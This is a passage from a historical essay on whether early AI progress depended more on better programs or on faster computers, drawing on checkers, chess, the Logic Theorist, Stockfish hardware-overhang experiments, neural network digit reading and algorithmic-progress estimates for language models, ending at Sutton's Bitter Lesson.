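The program became famous in 1962 for beating Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best in the country. Press coverage left the impression that computers had mastered checkers. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less favourable account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind a later program, Chinook. Chinook's analysis showed that the game was drawn until Nealey moved the last guard from his back row. Samuel's program then blundered too, but Nealey missed his chance to save the game. In a rematch the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. He did not become state champion until 1966, and Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, rated him at his best as one class below master.

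The program also lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing each other for the world championship. The Alberta account dates these games to 1966, but Schaeffer and Lake give 1965, as does Samuel for his match with Hellman. Samuel, however, remembered a draw with Hellman in one hurried game over the board. Schaeffer and Lake report that he apologised in letters for the belief that the program had solved checkers, and admitted that he did not know how to make it good enough to compete with the world champion.

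The checkers program Chinook became world champion in 1994, when Marion Tinsley resigned the title because of his health. Its scoring formula had 25 features, about as many as the 27 Samuel was using in 1967, and its builders chose the weights after long discussions with an expert, not by machine learning. Chinook relied less on learning than Samuel's program and had far more calculation and storage. In a match it searched to an average minimum depth of nineteen moves, compared with Samuel's three in 1959, and it stored the exact result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion of them. Its features were probably also better than Samuel's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hardware.

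### The price of learning

*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), presents Samuel as a forerunner of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote in the early 1990s. Like Samuel's program, TD-Gammon learned by making its score for each position agree with its score for a later one. But it did not need Samuel's list of features, because it used a neural network that learned useful combinations from little more than the positions of the pieces.

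The first version of TD-Gammon started from random weights and trained on about 300,000 games against itself, whereas Samuel's first test series in checkers had 28 games. That training made it as good as the best earlier backgammon programs, which relied on extensive expert knowledge. Later versions added specialist backgammon features, trained for up to 1.5 million games, and played close to the level of the best human players.

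An IBM 704 would probably have needed years to train Tesauro's backgammon network. The first version had 198 inputs and 40 intermediate units, so scoring one position takes about 8,000 multiplications. A typical throw of the dice leaves some 20 positions to compare. At 228 microseconds a multiplication, that is 36 seconds for every move. If a game lasts fifty moves, 300,000 games would take about 17 years. Skipping the many inputs that are zero might cut this to a few years, but adjusting the weights would add more time. Tesauro put much less knowledge of backgammon into his program than Samuel had put into his checkers program, but he needed a far faster machine.

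Conversation is harder still, because it has no rule book from which a machine could generate its own practice. The examples have to come from people, so the machine needs a great deal of data as well as compute. Sutton later argued that this kind of learning wins in the long run because computers keep improving, and today's language models use it on a far larger scale than Samuel could. Getting the program by teaching a machine, as Turing proposed, would therefore have taken a much larger computer than the founders had, so they could not say that only the program was missing.

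## The Dartmouth proposal and the argument from search

The Dartmouth proposal discusses hardware and programming in two sentences under the heading "Automatic Computers". In the first, McCarthy and colleagues restate the principle of universality. In the second, they grant that the speed and memory of computers of the time "may be insufficient" for many of the brain's higher functions, but name people's inability to write programs "taking full advantage of what we have" as the major obstacle. They give no argument for this ranking, although Shannon had published most of a good argument for it five years earlier.

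### Two readings of one sentence

The Dartmouth proposal can be read as claiming that the computers of 1955 were already adequate, and that a good enough programmer could have made an IBM 701 think. It could also be making the weaker claim that programmers were using only a small part of what the machines could do, so better programs would bring the next advances even if a thinking machine eventually required a more powerful computer.

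The wording favours the weak reading. The Dartmouth proposal says that the computers of the time may be too slow and too small for many functions of intelligence, which nobody who thought them sufficient would write. Its complaint about programs is that they leave capacity unused, and that could be true even if the machines were much too small.

The plan for the summer also fits the weak reading. McCarthy and his colleagues hoped that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of their problems, which required only some room for improvement on existing machines. The budget they sent to the Rockefeller Foundation came to $13,500 (its items add up to $13,000) for salaries, train fares, rent and a secretary. It included nothing for computer time, and the whole sum was less than a month's rent on a basic 701. IBM might have lent them a machine, but they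 evidently did not expect the summer's work to depend on one.

McCarthy later defended the strong reading, writing that computers had been fast enough by the 1970s. People who quote the Dartmouth sentence as making the same claim leave out its first half, which says that the computers of the time may have lacked the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But even the weak reading implies that in 1955 a better program would have helped more than a bigger machine.

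### What the authors knew about trial and error

An argument for this begins under another of the proposal's topics, the size of a calculation. McCarthy and colleagues consider well-defined problems, those for which a machine can test whether a proposed answer is right. A computer can solve any such problem by trying all possible answers in order. They call this method inefficient and add that ruling it out properly would take a theory of how complex a device each calculation needs. Shannon and McCarthy had only partial results towards such a theory. Without it, nobody could say how large a machine a given mental task required, so McCarthy and colleagues could not have known whether the machines of 1955 were large enough.

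Shannon showed that the average function of *n* yes-or-no inputs needs a circuit with about 2ⁿ contacts, which for thirty inputs is a billion. Minsky noted this discouraging result in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), but thought that useful machines usually escape the "disaster", presumably because engineers build them from functions that have already proved useful. It is reasonable to hope that the same is true of intelligence, but this does not tell us how large an intelligent machine must be.

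The proposal asks for more theoretical work on neuron nets and suggests studying several existing schemes for self-improvement, partly in the abstract. It does not ask for larger machines for either topic, although size mattered most for nets. Minsky had built a learning net in 1951 from about 3,000 valves, and it imitated some forty neurons. Rochester had been simulating nets on IBM's computers. In his statement attached to the full proposal, he reported that there were "too many unknown links" between the activity of neurons and problem solving for the approach to work yet. The results he published with three colleagues in 1956 came from a first net of 69 neurons and a second of 512. At a round figure of 10^10 cells, the brain has about twenty million times as many as the second net. With nets that small, they could not tell whether a failure came from a wrong theory or from too few neurons.

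Rochester also considered using chance to make a computer show originality. He wrote that if the machine carried out a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps, the result would probably be chaos. Random trials usually fail because only a tiny fraction of the possible actions are acceptable, so the machine would need something like a hunch. He could not say "how many years or generations" it would take to write such a program. In his own statement, McCarthy also doubted that a machine could learn any very complicated behaviour by direct trial and error on the relation between its senses and its movements. He wanted it to use a language to make and test conjectures. Minsky, in his, expected a learning machine that could not form abstractions to progress in "painfully slow steps".

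These are good reasons to distrust blind trial, but the four men who wrote the proposal had little experience of the alternative. McCarthy says in *The Dartmouth Conference*, his 1987 recollections, that he did not think much about using computers until 1955. At the workshop, he writes, only Samuel and the team of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had results from computer programs, while "Minsky and I had theories". Shannon had built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze, and had planned a chess program in detail, but when the four called programming the major obstacle, none of them had a computer program that solved the kind of problem they had in mind.

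### Shannon's chess count

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out what it would cost to try everything. A computer can in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and then working backwards, as Samuel's program did from a few moves ahead. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities (30 × 30, rounded up). A typical game lasts about 40 moves:

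(10^3)^40 = 10^120 variations

10^120 ÷ 10^6 a second = 10^114 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^106 years

Shannon printed "over 10^90 years", which is true but too low by sixteen powers of ten. A larger store would not make the plan practical. Shannon also considered a dictionary giving the right move for every possible position, and estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries. At 12 bits per move, the dictionary would take up some 10^35 times the store Turing wanted for the imitation game.

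He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. The score counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for badly placed pawns and for the number of moves available to each side. Looking three moves ahead for each side means about 10^9 positions. At a microsecond each, which he called very optimistic, that takes more than 16 minutes a move and about 10 hours for the machine's half of a game. Time limits this exhaustive search long before memory does, because the search needs only about 3,000 bits of working memory, three times the store of the Manchester Baby.

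Each extra move by both sides multiplies the work by a thousand, so a computer a million times faster would look only two moves further ahead in the same time. If *b* is the number of choices considered at each turn and *d* the number of moves by each side, the number of positions N and the depth are related by:

N = b^(2d), so d = log N ÷ (2 log b)

Speed raises N, and the depth grows only with the logarithm of N. Selection lowers *b*, which helps far more.

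| Speed of the machine | Positions in about 16 minutes | Depth with all 30 moves | Depth with 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's, one position a microsecond | 10^9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| a thousand times faster | 10^12 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| a million times faster | 10^15 | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| a hundred million times faster | 10^17 | 5.8 | 10.9 |

A program that could reliably narrow thirty moves to six would search more moves ahead on Shannon's machine than a program that considered every move on a machine a million times faster. The last row roughly represents the present day. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that a large modern computer is about 10^8 times faster than the one Shannon imagined, which is still nowhere near fast enough to finish the search.

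Chess masters examine very few of the possible lines of play. Shannon cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked masters to think aloud while they chose a move. One of them examined 16 variations and 44 positions, whereas the machine would have to examine a billion positions to look three moves ahead. Shannon suggested two rules to make the machine's search more like a master's. One would stop it from scoring a position in the middle of an exchange, when a count of the pieces is misleading. The other would rank moves by how forceful they are, so that the machine considered checks, captures and threats first and followed fewer of the other moves as it looked deeper.

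Shannon thought the machine should use more "brutal calculation" than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at analysis. But he added that, with the possibilities growing a thousandfold every move, "a little selection goes a long way". He believed that a computer with both improvements would play a fairly strong game at about human speed. This is close to the strong reading of the Dartmouth sentence, but only for chess.

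### Heuristics

A rule that picks out promising moves is a heuristic. Minsky defined a heuristic as any method or trick that improves the efficiency of a problem-solving system, and he allowed it to fail occasionally if it helps overall. By 1961 he was arguing that for any problem "worthy of the name", searching through all the possibilities is too inefficient to be practical. Even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to search every possibility in chess.

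The comparison holds at rough modern values. About 10^68 particles, each acting 10^24 times a second, would need 10^28 seconds, about twenty billion times the age of the universe.

In the same article Minsky gave an example of what a better method can save. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with 10 options at each. Blind search may need 10^20 trials. If someone supplies four intermediate goals, the problem divides into five stretches of four steps:

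5 × 10^4 = 50,000 trials

At a million trials a second, the first search takes three million years and the second a twentieth of a second. No engineer could speed up a machine by that much, so it was sensible to put clever people to work on methods. But the intermediate goals have to be found, and if the machine must find them itself, the time it spends looking reduces the saving.

### The Logic Theorist

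Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They began with chess, moved to geometry in October 1955, and soon switched to symbolic logic so that they wouldn't have to program a computer to handle diagrams. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

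The program works backwards from the theorem to statements it already has. Its simplest method, substitution, replaces the letters in a known statement. One axiom is that "p or p" implies p. Replacing p with not-p gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p". This proves the program's first theorem, that if p implies not-p, then not-p.

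If substitution fails, the program looks for an easier problem. To prove q, it can look for a known statement of the form "p implies q" and try to prove p instead, a method called detachment. In chaining, it proves "p implies r" through an intermediate statement. For example, "p implies p" follows from "p implies (p or p)" and "(p or p) implies p". Each new subproblem can lead to others, so the search still branches, but only in directions that bear on the theorem. The alternative is to generate every possible proof until one happens to prove the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the old joke about monkeys typing the museum's books.

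The program worked before any computer ran it. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager 2026) recounts that Newell and Simon wrote it for an imaginary machine, and that Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted as the components. They passed cards to one another and were far slower than any computer of 1956, yet the procedure found proofs. This is the best early evidence for the founders' view, because it shows that this task had lacked a program, not a faster computer. The first proof by machine came in August 1956 on RAND's JOHNNIAC, and the team reported in 1957 that the program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*.

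Moews and Shrager also tested how well the 1956 program worked. Moews transcribed its roughly 300 instructions from the RAND report and wrote an interpreter for the imaginary machine. He had to fix a routine that never finished because it kept replacing a letter with an expression containing the same letter, and he rewrote parts of the chaining method. He then ran the code, probably the first time a computer rather than people had done so. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems, although it stopped generating new subproblems after about 50 attempts at substitution. A 1963 teaching version, about ten times as long, produced 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. The 1956 program's score is partly due to Moews's repairs, but it shows that a short list of good methods needs little calculation when the theorems are easy.

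Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that the Logic Theorist could never prove one of the theorems, "p or not-not-not-p", because its methods could not produce a proof. A faster computer would not have helped. But on the theorems the program did prove, Newell, Shaw and Simon found that time rose steeply with the length of the proof, so the heuristics had slowed the growth of the search but had not stopped it. About half of the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others between one and five minutes, but a few took between 15 and 45.

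The team also had trouble with memory. A program that creates its own subproblems needs an unpredictable amount of space for each, so they developed a series of programming languages that stored information in lists. Each item was stored with the address of the next, and the pair filled a whole word of JOHNNIAC's memory. The machine's fast store held 4,096 words for both the program and its lists. According to Moews and Shrager, the team used the third language to revise the Logic Theorist but soon abandoned it because it took up too much memory. The 1957 version of the Logic Theorist also had limits on time and space.

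### Chess with goals

Newell, Shaw and Simon returned to chess in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) and compared the programs of the day. A program from a group at Los Alamos considered every legal move, two moves deep for each side. To make this practical, the group had shrunk the board to six squares by six and removed the bishops, and the program still took about 12 minutes a move. Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM used the full board, but their program considered only seven plausible moves at each turn. That makes 7^4, or 2,401, final positions, which took an IBM 704 about eight minutes. If it had considered all thirty legal moves, there would have been 810,000 positions, and each move would have taken 45 hours at the same pace.

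Their own program was even more selective. They organised it around goals, such as keeping the king safe, staying ahead in material and controlling the centre of the board. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves, and the program checked each proposed move against the other goals. A move that gained ground in the centre but exposed the king would fail. The program followed a line of play only until the position had settled, much as Shannon had suggested.

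They expected this program to take between one and ten hours a move on JOHNNIAC. It would examine far fewer positions than the others but be much slower. One reason was their list language, which was convenient to write in but slow to run. The other, more general reason is that working out which moves deserve attention itself takes computation, and more sensible choices take more of it. Bernstein's program already spent about a fifth of a second, or some 8,000 instructions, on each position, where Shannon had allowed a microsecond.

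### What the argument leaves open

The argument from search shows that speed without better programs is not enough. The founders' belief also requires that better programs be enough without more speed, and neither Shannon's count nor Minsky's galaxy example supports that. Minsky concluded only that "we cannot expect improvements in 'hardware' alone to solve all our problems". The strong reading would also need evidence that the calculation left over after good selection fits on the machines available.

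Faster hardware also helps more when a program is selective. A machine a million times faster can search only two moves deeper if the program considers all thirty choices, but nearly four moves deeper if it considers six. So the calculation that makes faster hardware look useless applies to the worst programs, and becomes less relevant as programs improve. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and more efficient full search allowed programs that considered nearly every move to overtake them.

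Early workers knew that they were short of machine time. *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a chess project that McCarthy had begun and that a group of second-year students took over in the autumn of 1959. The students wanted only to solve problems in which one side must force checkmate in three moves, but even these took too long to search exhaustively, so the program needed a way to pick good moves. With about 30 choices at each move, three moves by one side and two replies give 30^5, or about 24 million, sequences. If each takes a thousand instructions, an IBM 704 would need about a week per problem. A faster computer would also have helped, but the students could only improve the program. Researchers in that position had a practical reason to treat programming as the obstacle.

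The argument also assumes a well-defined problem with a mechanical test for a right answer, which chess and logic have but conversation does not. Suppose a machine in the imitation game must choose a reply of 100 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible strings. At Shannon's estimate of one bit a letter, perfect knowledge of the patterns of English would cut them to about 10^30, a far greater reduction than any chess heuristic offers. Checking those at a million a second would still take about 4 × 10^16 years, and nobody knew how to write the check. A good program would construct its reply instead of searching for it, but the argument from search does not show how much calculation that would take.

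Minsky considered another way to avoid blind search, which he called hill-climbing. A machine adjusts many settings a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve its score. He saw a great advantage in this method, because the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But he doubted that it would work on difficult problems, because most small changes would make no difference to the score and the machine would wander without finding a direction that improved it. Engineers now train language models by a form of hill-climbing on billions of settings. This required better ideas about how to arrange the settings so that small changes would affect the score, which Minsky could fairly have counted as programming. It also required more calculation than any computer of 1961 could have done.

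## Separating better programs from faster machines

Programs and machines both improved after 1956, so the record of progress does not show how much each contributed. An experimenter can separate their effects by running an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old one. The second experiment is almost a direct test of the founders' belief, because it measures what an old machine could have done with a program that nobody had written yet.

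### Four combinations

Two programs and two machines make four pairings. If E(program, machine) is the performance of each pairing, the whole improvement is E(new, new) − E(old, old). The faster machine alone contributes E(old, new) − E(old, old), and the better program alone contributes E(new, old) − E(old, old). These two gains usually do not add up to the whole. The remainder is the interaction:

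E(new, new) − E(new, old) − E(old, new) + E(old, old)

Suppose an old program scores 1,000 points on the old machine and 1,400 on the new one, while a new program scores 1,100 and 2,000. Of the total gain of 1,000 points, changing only the machine adds 400 and changing only the program adds 100. The other 500 appear only when both change. Hardware gets credit for 40 per cent of the gain if we count the machine change first, and 90 per cent if we count the program change first.

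The effects of better programs and faster machines interact because programmers write for the machines they have. Modern chess programs keep a large table of positions they have already examined, so they would run short of memory on an old computer. They also share the search among many processors. Hardly any chess program before 1996 could use several processors well, so a typical program from that time would leave most of a modern computer idle.

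In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for two matches between an old chess program and a new one, to separate better programming from faster hardware. One match would find how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one on the old one's hardware. The other would find how much extra compute the old program needs to match the new one at modern strength. The first measures improvement at the job the old program was built for, and the second also includes adaptation to bigger machines. He wanted to leave out tables of solved endgames and anything else that took more computing to produce than the older programmers had available.

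### Deep Blue and the home computer

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov mostly by calculation. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second. It usually searched about twelve moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and followed forcing lines further. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the engineer who designed its chess chips, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that it had 480 of them, attached to 30 ordinary processors. Each chip could handle 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the machine reached about a fifth of its theoretical peak.

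Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chess chips did for each position. At 200 million positions a second, that comes to as many as 8 × 10^12 instructions a second, nearly three times Moravec's rating of the machine. IBM's figure of 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second is far lower, presumably because it leaves out the chess chips.

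Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how much of this a better program would have saved. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), he limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong 2016 program without a neural network, could examine. He had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs, then matched the results to the speeds of old processors. He measured strength by the Elo rating, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent.

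Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 486 home computer sold in 1994. Deep Blue had more than 100,000 times as much computing power, by Hsu's figure. Hippke put the gain from software at a factor of 100 to 1,000 because he compared Stockfish with the best programs on ordinary computers, not with Deep Blue.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) revised the date a year later, using measured speeds of Stockfish on old computers instead of general processor ratings. It estimated that Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997. Programs of the period did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so the overhang was about ten years. The 1997 date depends on thinking time. By Hippke's figures, Stockfish on a 1995 Pentium could examine about 1.1 million positions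 in three minutes, enough for a rating of about 3200.

The same experiment shows how unevenly compute pays. Each row below allows the program a sixteenth of the positions in the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold cut in computing power hardly matters at the top of the range, but at the bottom it turns a world-class player into a good club player. The effect of hardware on chess strength therefore depends on how much computing power the program starts with. The figures are rough, because Hippke kept the memory constant and because matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate the differences.

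Neural networks performed worse on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a network, needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach a rating of 3000 on the equivalent of a 1990s Pentium. Some of the best modern methods therefore do not help on an old computer, and some would not fit in its memory.

### Old programs on new machines

For the opposite test, Hippke chose Rebel 6, from one of the strongest families of chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), he ran it on a modern computer against a current Stockfish, and it lost all 1,000 games. The result shows that the gap between the programs is very wide, but its size can't be calculated from a match in which one side lost every game.

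He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. A good home processor from 2021 ran the program about eight times as fast as one from 2013. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, so better software contributed more than faster hardware over those eight years.

| | Processor of 2013 | Processor of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | starting point | +189 points |
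| Stockfish 13 (2021) | +379 or +631 points | not measured |

The two values for the newer program come from a public rating list and from the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points by the gap each one gives and concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. But both gaps appear to compare the programs on equal hardware, so they would measure the gain from software alone. If so, the whole improvement is each gap plus the 189 points, and the share of compute falls to between 23 and 33 per cent.

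Further runs by Hippke covered a longer period and gave a different answer. The results suggested that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. By that measure hardware mattered more, but software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, which the old program could not do at any affordable speed.

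### Thompson's regressions and Grace's six domains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed much more of the improvement to computing power. They collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957, starting with Bernstein's, to 2019 and fitted a straight line to 31 of them. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the differences in rating. They concluded that everything else, including better algorithms, explained only 12 per cent.

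If programmers improved their methods steadily while computers got faster, a regression of this kind cannot separate the two effects and includes both in its estimate for computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing their result as the contribution of computing power and, implicitly, of the changes in algorithms needed to harness it. They give chess speeds in positions per second, which also depend on the program's efficiency.

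In Hippke's table, Stockfish 8, the same program throughout, gained only about 80 points for each tenfold increase between 1.1 and 17.5 million positions a move. The historical record shows 242, so much of the difference must come from new programs that made better use of the extra speed. At lower speeds, Stockfish 8 gained as much as the regression predicts or more, so the 88 per cent may be less misleading for early chess than for recent chess.

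In Go, computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the differences in rating among 104 results, although a tenfold increase was worth almost the same number of points, 246. The method used by Go programs improved suddenly in 2006, when programmers began to judge moves by playing out many partly random games to the end. A jump like that weakens the link between speed and strength. Hardware still mattered after the change, since Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

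Their other cases were weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing power cut the error in predicted temperature by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and computing power accounted for 73 to 94 per cent of the variation. The protein result is based on five systems and the oil result on one company, BP, so neither shows much about computing in general.

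Nine years earlier, Katja Grace had reached a more balanced verdict in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware across logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. In chess, she estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the gain of some fifty rating points a year, though she called the evidence very noisy.

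One episode in her chess data shows why. In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved its programs to a faster computer, which raised the average rating by 120 points. A new program, Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and the top rating jumped. Someone with only the Swedish list could credit the whole jump to the computer, but two other lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a jump.

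Grace found the interaction in logic puzzles too. In competitions for programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, the organisers kept the hardware fixed and drew new random problems each time. For one group of problems, the types that had taken over 100 seconds took about an eighth as long two years later, while those that had taken less than a second took about one and a half times as long. The new programs were better suited to large problems and worse at small ones. (A second group, of harder problems, did not show the pattern.)

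Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which examples people choose. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 report in which the US president's science advisers said that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their best-known example was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Grace thought the example was very likely chosen to show a large speedup. Problems become famous when someone finds a much better method for them, and problems for which nobody did are easy to forget.

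### A neural network of 1989

People supplied most of the knowledge in chess programs of the 1990s, so a network that learns is a better comparison for Turing's child machine. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. The network had about 1,000 units and trained for three days on a workstation, using 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels.

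Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 network in *Deep Neural Nets* (Karpathy, 2022). His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster than the original. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test images, or 4.1 per cent. He then applied what researchers had learned in the intervening 33 years, without adding units or new images. He changed how the program measured errors and adjusted the network's connections, shifted the training images slightly to add variety, and randomly switched off some units during training to prevent memorisation. The error fell to 1.6 per cent, or 32 images.

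Modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors on the same data. Training took more compute, because the shifted images needed more than twice as many passes through the training set, but the finished network took about as long to read a digit as the original.

Karpathy also found that training on about seven times as many images reduced errors even with the 1989 methods, and that combining more images with modern methods reduced them further. LeCun's group could have had some of this improvement without new ideas if they had been able to collect the images and wait for the training to finish. Beyond that, Karpathy expected further progress to need a larger network, and so more compute to read each digit.

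### Language models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020 OpenAI reported that a 2019 network could match AlexNet, the winner of a major image-recognition contest in 2012, with 1/44 of the training compute. The compute required had therefore halved about every sixteen months.

Language models seem to have improved faster. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. That is a gain of nearly threefold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues gave two estimates, about threefold and about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. Over ten years, a threefold yearly gain compounds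 to about 59,000-fold and a sixfold gain to about 60 million-fold.

Ho acknowledges that such estimates are difficult. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Ho, 2024) observes that research sometimes brings steady small refinements and sometimes a large advance such as the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which most language models now depend. The usual calculation treats each improvement as multiplying a developer's compute by a factor that is the same for small and large models. If the factor depends on model size, a yearly rate of progress is misleading outside the range of sizes in which researchers measured it.

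Hans Gundlach and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier work implied that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they accounted for a factor of less than 10. Innovations they had not tested added another factor of less than 10, for a total under 100. They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with compute. Including this effect, they explained a factor of nearly 7,000. Most of the efficiency gain therefore came from a program that needs a big machine to reach its full advantage.

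Finding such programs may also take a lot of computing power. Peter Barnett examined 36 innovations used in two leading language models and found in 2025 that the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive ones had been doubling every year. Yet he estimated that developers could have made about half of the 36 with only eight modern graphics chips. The same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on spending by four AI companies to study whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. Their results suggested that they could under one version of their model, but not under another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

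These results do not settle whether ideas or experiments limit research today. The inventors of the Transformer trained their larger model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days, a modest amount of computing for 2017. But they could try several designs in a month, which a researcher with a slower machine could not have done.

### Today's programs on a machine of 1956

Hippke found that Stockfish examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 home computer from 1989. An IBM 704 executed about 39,000 instructions a second, perhaps a 250th as many as the 386. Stockfish would therefore examine about four positions a second on the 704, close to the five that Bernstein's program examined. It would need about 18 minutes a move to examine 4,300 positions and play like a good club player. To reach Kasparov's level, it would need between five and six hours a move, or more than a week for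 its half of a forty-move game.

These times are optimistic, because Stockfish and its tables would not fit in the 704's 37 kilobytes of fast store. A programmer would have to rewrite it to fit, and it would lose some strength. Even so, a 704 could probably have played far better chess than it did in the 1950s. A 1984 Novag chess computer with a cheap 6502 processor reached a rating of 1631, and much of what its programmers knew would have worked on a 704. The weak reading of the Dartmouth proposal, that programmers were using little of what their machines could do, was right about chess, but the strong reading was right only if a week's wait was acceptable.

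But nobody could have developed Stockfish on a 704. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of quick games between the old version and the new one. If a 704 took 18 minutes a move, testing one change with a thousand games of forty moves a side would take nearly three years.

The digit-reading network of 1989 comes surprisingly close to fitting. It has some 64,000 connections but only 9,760 separate adjustable numbers, because many connections share the same one. A 704 with 8,192 words could hold most of them, and larger models had up to 32,768 words. A training pass needs roughly three multiplications for each connection and each image:

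7,291 images × 23 passes × 64,000 × 3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 multiplications

3.2 × 10^10 × 228 microseconds ≈ 7.3 million seconds, or about 85 days

Including additions and transfers from tape, training would have taken perhaps half a year. The machine would then have taken perhaps 20 seconds to read a digit. So a computer of 1956 could have learned to read handwritten digits if someone had known what program to write and had collected the examples. This example is the strongest support for the founders' view, because the missing program was short and the machine was big enough to learn the rest. But at two training runs a year, they would have had little chance of discovering the right design by experiment.

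Language is far outside this range. The smaller of the first two Transformers, which translated between European languages, took about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. If a 704 instruction counts as one FLOP, the machine could do about 1.2 × 10^12 a year, and the training would take 2.7 million years. Improvement of threefold a year for the nine years since 2017 would reduce this to about 140 years, and sixfold a year would reduce it to about three months. The three-month figure is absurd because the model has 65 million adjustable numbers, and an 8,192-word store could hold only about one in 8,000 of them. Researchers measured those rates on large machines, and much of the improvement works only on large machines.

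## The bitter lesson

Many methods invented since 1956 work well only on large machines. Richard Sutton, who treats Samuel as a forerunner in his textbook on reinforcement learning, considered this the mark of a good method. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (13 March 2019), he argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

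### The argument

Sutton argues that because the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, far more powerful computers become available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. He thinks most researchers have worked as if their computers would never improve. They put human knowledge into their programs because that is one of the few ways to make a program better on a fixed machine.

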